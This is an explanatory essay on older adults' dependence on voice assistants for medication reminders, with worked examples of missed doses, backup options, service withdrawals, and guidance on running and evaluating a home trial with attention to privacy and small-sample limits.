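Suppose a woman takes two doses of medicine a day, or 60 a month. Without help she forgets 10% of them, so she misses 6. Her speaker then starts reminding her of each dose. It fails 2% of the time, its failures are unrelated to when she forgets, and she takes every dose it reminds her about. These figures are invented to illustrate the risk.

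If she still tries to remember, she misses a dose only when the speaker fails and she also forgets. That comes to 60 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.12 doses a month, or about one every eight months. If she has stopped trying, she misses a dose whenever the speaker fails, which is 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 doses a month.

Then the speaker stops working for a week, during which she should take 14 doses.

| Doses missed | No reminders | Reminders, and she still tries to remember | Reminders, and she has stopped trying |
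|---|---|---|---|
| In an ordinary month (60 doses) | 6 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| In a one-week outage (14 doses) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 14 |
| In a year with one such outage (720 doses) | 72 | About 3 | About 28 |

Even if she has stopped trying, she misses far fewer doses over the year than she would without reminders, so a study that measured only the average number of missed doses would correctly find a benefit. But about half of her missed doses now fall in one week, and with some medicines, missing 14 doses in a row is much more dangerous than missing 72 spread over the year.

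More reliable reminders don't solve this. If the speaker failed only 0.5% of the time, she would miss just 0.3 doses in an ordinary month, but she would still miss all 14 in the outage. She would have even less reason to keep trying. More reliable reminders can therefore help her more on average while leaving her more vulnerable when they fail.

In practice, people might miss fewer or more doses than this. Most would notice within a day or two that the speaker had gone silent, so few would miss all 14 doses. But the woman may forget at the same times the speaker fails, for example on a day out, when she can't hear it and her routine has changed. In the worst case, even someone who still tries to remember would miss 1.2 doses a month.

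### Choosing a backup

A backup is useful only if it keeps working when the speaker doesn't. A second Echo in the bedroom fails this test because it uses the same Wi-Fi, account and servers.

| Backup | What it adds | When it lets her down | What it does for her own memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill box with a compartment for each dose | Shows whether she has taken a dose, without power or internet | When she doesn't look, or nobody has filled it | Keeps her checking for herself |
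| Second alarm, on a phone or battery clock | Sounds when the speaker is silent | When its battery is flat or she is out of earshot | Little, since she can lean on it too |
| A person who checks | Notices confusion, illness or a changed prescription | When they are ill, away, or have stopped checking because the speaker seems to work | Depends on whether they ask her or tell her |

The second alarm reduces missed doses the most. If it also fails 2% of the time, independently of the speaker, the woman who has stopped trying would miss about 0.02 doses in an ordinary month and 0.28 during the week's outage. It doesn't restore her habit of remembering, though, and two alarms for one dose may confuse her about whether she has already taken it. A pill box shows whether she has, so the two work well together.

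Having someone check in takes more effort than any other backup, but only a person can find out why an older person missed a dose. For most tablets, a weekly look at the pill box is probably enough. For a medicine that must never be missed, someone should check daily during any outage, and the household should decide in advance who will do it.

*Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* recommends that designers make assistants work offline so that people can still use them when the internet or power fails. For reminders, that would mean storing the schedule on the speaker and fitting the speaker with a battery.

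### When the company ends the service

People can lose a feature temporarily in an outage, or permanently if the company withdraws it. Amazon has repeatedly withdrawn features that families used for care.

Alexa Care Hub was a free service that let relatives follow an older person's activity. In December 2021, Amazon announced its replacement, Alexa Together, which cost $19.99 a month after a six-month trial (Engelman, 2022, *Alexa Together*). A daughter could set reminders on her mother's speaker from her phone and get an alert if no activity had been detected in the house by a chosen time in the morning. The service also included an emergency helpline and could work with fall detectors. Amazon closed it in June 2024, so a family that started with Care Hub had to change its arrangements twice in less than three years.

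At the launch, Amazon promised that beyond the subscription and a device, "the aging customer doesn't need to do anything else." One of Robin's users hoped for the same convenience, asking whether it would "just work". But someone who never had to do anything for the service may not know what it did for her, and so may not know what to replace when it closes.

Other closures were smaller or offered more compensation:

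- In 2023 Amazon stopped supporting Halo, its range of health-tracking wristbands and a bedside sleep tracker. It refunded devices bought in the previous 12 months, along with unused subscription fees.
- The free Alexa Guard service could listen for smoke and carbon monoxide alarms. Amazon moved this to Emergency Assist, at $5.99 a month, according to CE Pro's *Amazon to Shutter Alexa Guard in Favor of New Paid Service* (2023).
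- In May 2026 Amazon withdrew the Alexa Routines Kit, a tool for developers, and pointed them to other tools, according to Amazon's *Deprecated Features*. Any voice app built on it would need reworking.

In October 2026 Amazon also stopped several older Echo speakers from switching to a wired audio source by voice (Keverenge, 2026, *Amazon is taking away this Alexa feature from Echo speakers*). Owners can still switch in the Alexa app, but the app requires a screen, so it is no use to Margaret, though for most people the change is a small nuisance.

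Refunds and replacements make up for the lost money and function, but they don't bring back a habit that has lapsed. In the example above, the woman who has stopped trying would keep missing 14 doses a week until someone noticed and set up something else.

Companies usually warn customers by email before ending a service, so somebody in the household should read the messages sent to the account. It also helps to keep a paper list of everything the speaker does, including the exact reminder times, because the family will need it to rebuild the arrangement elsewhere. A clinic that relies on an assistant should have its own replacement ready and insist on a notice period in the contract.

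### When dependence is a fair price

Some dependence is worth accepting. A deaf woman depends on her hearing aid, and a blind man may depend on a screen reader, software that reads a screen aloud. There is no reason to advise them to go without for practice, because practice won't bring back hearing or sight.

An's paper includes relational autonomy, an idea from feminist philosophy that explains why relying on a voice assistant needn't make people less independent. Someone can govern her own life by delegating a task to whoever can carry out her decision. If Margaret decides to hear the news at seven and the speaker reads it to her, the decision is still hers.

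An older person who can still remember nine doses of medicine out of ten could lose that ability by relying on a voice assistant's reminders. She may not notice the loss until the speaker fails. The failure itself is also harder to notice than a flat hearing aid battery, because nothing signals that a reminder is missing.

Keeping the ability to manage alone isn't always worth the effort. For someone whose memory is getting steadily worse, having to try to remember before the assistant helps may mean failing every day. People with memory problems in Chang and Reig's study felt they were becoming a burden to their carers and wanted assistants that would ease it. Care partners in Zubatiy's studies described relief when the speaker took over something they used to do themselves. A person whose memory is declining can reasonably leave all the remembering to the assistant, provided that the backup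 is another person or device and not their own memory.

Margaret could therefore rely completely on the speaker for the time and the news, and keep a battery radio in case it fails. For her pills, she would do better with a pill box she can read by touch and a reminder that comes 15 minutes after each dose is due.

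## Testing the assistant at home and watching for harm

A pill box and a late reminder look like a good plan for Margaret, but her family needs a home trial to find out whether they work before anyone relies on the speaker. The trial needs a record of how she managed beforehand, some training, close monitoring in the first weeks, another check once the novelty has worn off, and a short period without the device. Researchers have tried all of these stages except the period without the device.

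### Before the speaker arrives

Tang, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *I Want to Continue the Conversation, But She's Gone*, gave Echo Dots to 13 people aged 60 or over who lived alone, and followed them for eight weeks. Before installing the devices, they asked about health, social life and loneliness. On a scale from 3 to 9, where a higher score means less lonely, the average rose from 6.6 before the trial to 7.9 after it. Yet 12 of the 13 said their sense of social connection had not changed, so a family relying on only one of these results would have reached a different conclusion depending on which one it used. Weekly contact with the researchers may have raised the scores, and the study had no comparison group to rule this out.

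A baseline should also cover how the person already does each task, because a speaker might displace existing habits and calls from other people. Pradhan, Lazar and Findlater (2020), in *Use of Intelligent Voice Assistants by Older Adults with Low Technology Use*, studied seven people aged 65 to 83 who used a computer, phone or tablet less than once a day. All seven kept handwritten notes and paper calendars, and three had relatives or friends phone them about important things.

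Two weeks of notes on paper would be enough for Margaret. Her daughter could write down how many tablets were left in the box, who phoned or visited, and which subjects Margaret would rather keep private. Margaret can't be expected to predict how she will get on with the assistant. In a six-month study by Grigorovich, Harris and colleagues (2026), *Exploring integration and use of voice assistants with older adults over time*, all 20 participants said beforehand that the assistant would be easy to use. After a month, common problems included commands it didn't understand and search results it didn't read aloud.

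### Training, then leaving the room

Getting started can take longer than the family expects. In *Designing Voice-First Ambient Interfaces to Support Aging in Place*, Cuadra, Bethune and colleagues (2023) gave Echo Shows to the five people from the card-sorting interviews and followed them for about two months. One 82-year-old took almost a month to start because she couldn't find anywhere to plug in the speaker and a mobile hotspot. She turned out to already have Wi-Fi. The trial should start only once the speaker is working.

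The team also tested two voice apps. One asked how much the person's health limited seven everyday activities, such as bathing and dressing, and the other asked about happy memories. All five people managed the health questions with a researcher on the line. When the researchers asked them to do it again alone, four succeeded, but the fifth had trouble waking the device, a problem that would not have shown up in a demonstration with a helper present.

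Some mistakes also continue after the training. Four of Pradhan's seven participants said "Alexis" instead of "Alexa" on the first day, and two were still doing it in the third week. Margaret should therefore practise waking the speaker, stopping a reminder and finding the mute button by touch, then do all three again the next day without help.

### The first weeks

Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) give the most detailed record of what goes wrong in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*. They put Echo Dots in 15 homes for four weeks, with a separate audio recorder beside each one. Of 2,552 exchanges, 632 (25%) went wrong. The weekly error rate stayed between 20% and 30%, so practice did not noticeably help.

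Reminders failed often for such a simple function. The paper's text gives a failure rate of 35% for reminder exchanges, while its table implies about half. Most of the failures described in the text happened when someone tried to stop a reminder that was already ringing. One woman told Alexa, "I took my medicine," and it replied that it didn't know that. More than half of the 43 health questions also failed.

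A participant in Tang's study ran into a more dangerous version of this problem when she said "cancel the alarm" to silence her repeating alarm and the assistant deleted it. She also used an alarm for her medicines, though it's unclear from the paper whether that was the one she lost. After stopping a reminder, Margaret's daughter should check that the next day's reminder is still set.

Other studies make assistants look more reliable, partly because they count errors differently. *Adapting Voice Assistant Technology for Older Adults* (2025) followed 32 people aged 55 and over in 20 German households for twelve weeks and reports that only 4.9% of commands were wrong. That figure covers badly worded commands in the log, whereas Mahmood's team also counted correct commands that Alexa ignored or misunderstood. A family should count every failed attempt, including those when the assistant doesn't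 respond.

People don't always show that they have noticed a breakdown. Mahmood's participants reacted to or tried to fix about 80% of breakdowns and gave no visible sign of noticing the rest. In those cases, they may have noticed and not cared, but some may have believed a wrong answer.

Moments when the user gives up are also worth recording. After finishing the health questions, the diabetic participant in Cuadra's study asked Alexa three times for advice about a blister on his foot. Alexa didn't understand, and he said he wouldn't ask any more. He had already seen a doctor, but someone who hadn't might have needed a relative to notice that Alexa hadn't answered.

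### After the novelty has worn off

Use usually changes after the first few weeks. Pradhan's participants averaged about 60 commands each in the first week, 50 in the second and 40 in the third. Music fell from 24% of commands to 3%, but requests about grocery lists roughly doubled. This looks more like people learning what the speaker was good for than like disappointment. Reminders were an exception, because participants had liked the idea but five of the seven came to think reminders or alarms unreliable. One man didn't want to put his "life in the hands of a machine", and others worried that they would forget to set them.

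Check-ins can hide a decline in use. *Situated Understanding of Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), an earlier version of Mahmood's paper, reports that use fell over the month but jumped when the researchers got in touch. If Margaret's daughter phones every Sunday to ask about the speaker, Margaret's use that day will reflect the call more than her interest in the speaker.

Eight weeks may still be too early to judge. By then, 11 of Tang's 13 participants had gone from being comfortable with the device to relying on it, and one said she was "not going to go without it". Another had only got into using it in the last few weeks. Upadhyay, Heung and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people in a long-term care community who had used Alexa for at least a year for *Studying Exploration & Long-Term Use of Voice Assistants by Older Adults*. They had learned to use it through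 a training programme that encouraged them to explore, and they used it for daily routines, mental stimulation and socialising, and to improve their mood. But the researchers chose people who had adopted Alexa, so the study would have left out people like the retirement community residents who gave their Echoes away.

Privacy worries tend to be mild in these trials, and some fade. Most of the German participants never felt watched, and a few who did at first felt better by the end. Six of the seven participants in Pradhan's study had no concerns about Alexa recording them. Some worried about the people around them instead. One woman's grandson told the speaker to call the police on her, and she also feared that visitors would think she was crazy for talking to a machine.

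An older adult may worry less about a voice assistant because she has learned how it works, or because she has forgotten it is there. Asking her "Who can hear what you say to it?" at the start of the trial and again after three months helps to tell which. If she is calmer but her answer is less accurate, the trial hasn't shown that her privacy is safe.

### A week without it

In all the deployments that supplied a speaker, people could keep it afterwards, and most did. That is weak evidence that they valued it, because everyone in the German study kept theirs but said they wouldn't have bought one. Three of Mahmood's 15 households didn't keep theirs, one because the couple wanted a different colour. None of these studies tested how people managed once they no longer had the speaker.

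A family can test for dependence by unplugging the speaker. After about three months, Margaret could go without it for a day and, if that goes well, for a week. She should agree to the dates, keep her pill box, phone and pendant, and be free to stop at any time. Her daughter would check the pill box every day and compare the week's results with the notes from before the speaker arrived. If Margaret used to remember six evening tablets out of seven and now remembers two, she may have lost the habit. If a missed dose could be dangerous, someone should be there when it is due.

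If someone with failing memory relies on the speaker for all their reminders, the family should test the backup by switching the speaker off for a day and seeing whether the person meant to check on them turns up.

At the end, someone should ask Margaret whether she wants the speaker back on before they plug it in, because it is easier for her to say "leave it off" than to ask her daughter to take back a present.

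### Signs of trouble

The German researchers asked participants whether they had unplugged the device, muted it or switched off its camera. These are good questions because what people do may differ from what they say about privacy. The other checks below are suggestions based on the problems in these studies.

| Worry | What to check | Sign of trouble | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
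| Privacy | Muting | She mutes it whenever one particular person visits | She has learned to use the button well |
| Privacy | Moving or unplugging | It ends up in a cupboard or under a cloth | It was in the way, or she needed the socket |
| Privacy | Topics | She stops asking about her health after learning who can see the history | She has no more questions |
| Dependence | Her mood when it is off | Fear, or repeated attempts to restart it | Ordinary annoyance at losing the radio |
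| Dependence | Skills | The calendar is blank, or she can't say when her tablets are due | Her memory or eyesight has changed |
| Dependence | Contacts | A regular call or visit has stopped | The caller is ill or away |
| Safety | Reminders | A full compartment in the pill box, or a reminder that has vanished | She was out, or her doctor changed the prescription |
| Safety | Answers | She changed a medicine or delayed getting help because of what it told her | A pharmacist gave her the same advice |

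One sign is rarely enough to show that the assistant is doing harm. One of Pradhan's participants had used her computer about once a week and didn't touch it during the three-week trial. She may have been losing a skill, or she may have been glad to be rid of the computer, and somebody has to ask her to find out which.

Wrong answers are the hardest harm to catch because a person who believes them has no reason to report them. Another of Pradhan's participants asked Alexa about controlling diabetes and took its agreement with her doctor as proof that the advice was true. She wanted to check its answers on her computer, but it needed repair. Asking each week "Has it told you anything that changed what you did?" is therefore better than asking "Has it made any mistakes?"

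The family should also agree beforehand what will end the trial. From the day a call for help fails, they should no longer rely on the speaker for emergencies. If Margaret says she wants the speaker gone, that alone is enough to end the trial.

### Why the usage log can't show dependence

The log can't replace the questions, because heavy use can mean enjoyment, need or frustration. Someone who struggles with the speaker can look like one of its keenest users because retries add to their recorded use. When Mahmood's participants retried failed requests, 346 separate problems became 632 failed exchanges.

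Light use is just as ambiguous. A daily medicine reminder takes only one command to set up, so a woman could depend on it completely for a year while hardly ever speaking to the device, and her usage log would look like that of someone who had lost interest.

The usage figures didn't show that the woman with the decorated Echo Show was afraid to unplug it. She told Cuadra's team, "I need Alexa," yet her use fell between the first and second halves of the study. The team's papers also give different impressions of how much she used it. In the 2023 paper she averaged 17.4 interactions a day, more than twice as many as anyone else, but in the card-sorting paper her weekly median for the first five weeks was near the bottom of the group. The papers cover different periods and probably count interactions differently, so she may still have been the heaviest user.

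Her 121 "good morning" and "good night" greetings are more suggestive of dependence, but she could greet the speaker regularly without depending on it. Someone can use the log to decide what to ask about. To find out whether she is contented or dependent, they have to ask her and see how she copes when the speaker is off.

### When the test listens too

Collecting better evidence usually means recording more. Pradhan and colleagues chose not to collect the voice clips stored in the Alexa app, for privacy reasons. As a result, they couldn't tell what had happened in 437 of their 4,150 log entries, which were marked only "text not available" or "unknown".

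Mahmood's team built a recorder that started when a sensor detected the Echo's blue light and stopped ten seconds after the light went out. The researchers took some care over privacy. The recorder did not listen continuously, it showed a red light while recording, and participants heard sample recordings before they began.

The extra ten seconds of audio caught failures that ordinary logs miss. They also helped the team identify 15 occasions when Alexa woke by mistake, or about one per home over the four weeks, though a home with the television on all day might have more. But they also recorded people talking to each other. The earlier version of the paper counts 50 private conversations about Alexa and quotes a visitor talking to one participant about her shopping list, although a resident can't consent on a visitor's behalf.

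Privacy is difficult to study because, to find out whether a microphone bothers someone, researchers add another microphone and more listeners. Quinn, Chin and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy and Smart Speakers in Research With Older Adults*, point out that traces of the data also pass through research teams, app developers and outside services. The extra listening may change the result too. A woman who knows that a researcher reads her log may never ask about her bladder, and her embarrassing questions will then be missing from the study's record.

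Removing names doesn't fully solve this. The German researchers say they restrict access to their interviews and logs because they could not guarantee complete anonymity. Cuadra's paper changes its five participants' names but describes their work, hobbies and families in enough detail that a friend might recognise them.

A household can avoid most of this by collecting less. The pill box shows missed doses and a paper tally can track failed requests, both without recording audio. If the family does need the log, Margaret can choose one person to review it with her for one stated purpose, then delete it. A clinic running a trial should set a deletion date before it starts and hand over or close any research account when the trial ends.

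### What a small trial can't rule out

Suppose a trial ends and nobody has come to harm. How reassuring that is depends on how many people took part.

If each person has the same chance *p* of harm during the trial, the chance that none of the *n* people is harmed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. At any higher value of *p*, a trial would be free of harm less than one time in 20. Solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

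| People in the trial, none harmed | Example of a study this size | 95% upper limit on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Margaret's own trial | 95% |
| 5 | Cuadra and colleagues | 45% |
| 7 | Pradhan and colleagues | 35% |
| 13 | Tang and colleagues | 21% |
| 38 | The retirement community focus groups | 8% |
| 299 | None of these | 1% |

These studies serve only as examples of sample size, since they looked at use and errors and did not set out to count harms. The true rate of harm could be close to zero, so a limit of 21% does not mean that a fifth of users will probably come to harm. But a harm-free trial of 13 people can't distinguish a rate near zero from a rate of one in ten, which would be alarming for a device that reminds people to take their medicine.

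Even these limits are optimistic, because they assume that the researchers would notice every harm and that the participants are like the people who will use the device later. Tang's team screened out people with significant cognitive impairment, who may be the most likely to miss a dose or believe a wrong answer. The limits also apply only to the length of the trial, so researchers who see no harm in eight weeks have learned little about a skill that takes two years to fade.

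Margaret's family can learn more by counting reminders. If all 28 evening reminders work during a four-week trial, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 10% for the failure rate, or nearly three failures every four weeks. This assumes that failures are independent, which they won't be if the Wi-Fi goes down for several days. So a month without failures doesn't justify putting away the pill box.

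The family learns much more from a failure. If one reminder disappears without warning, they know it can happen with that speaker in that kitchen, and they can change the plan without waiting for a larger study.
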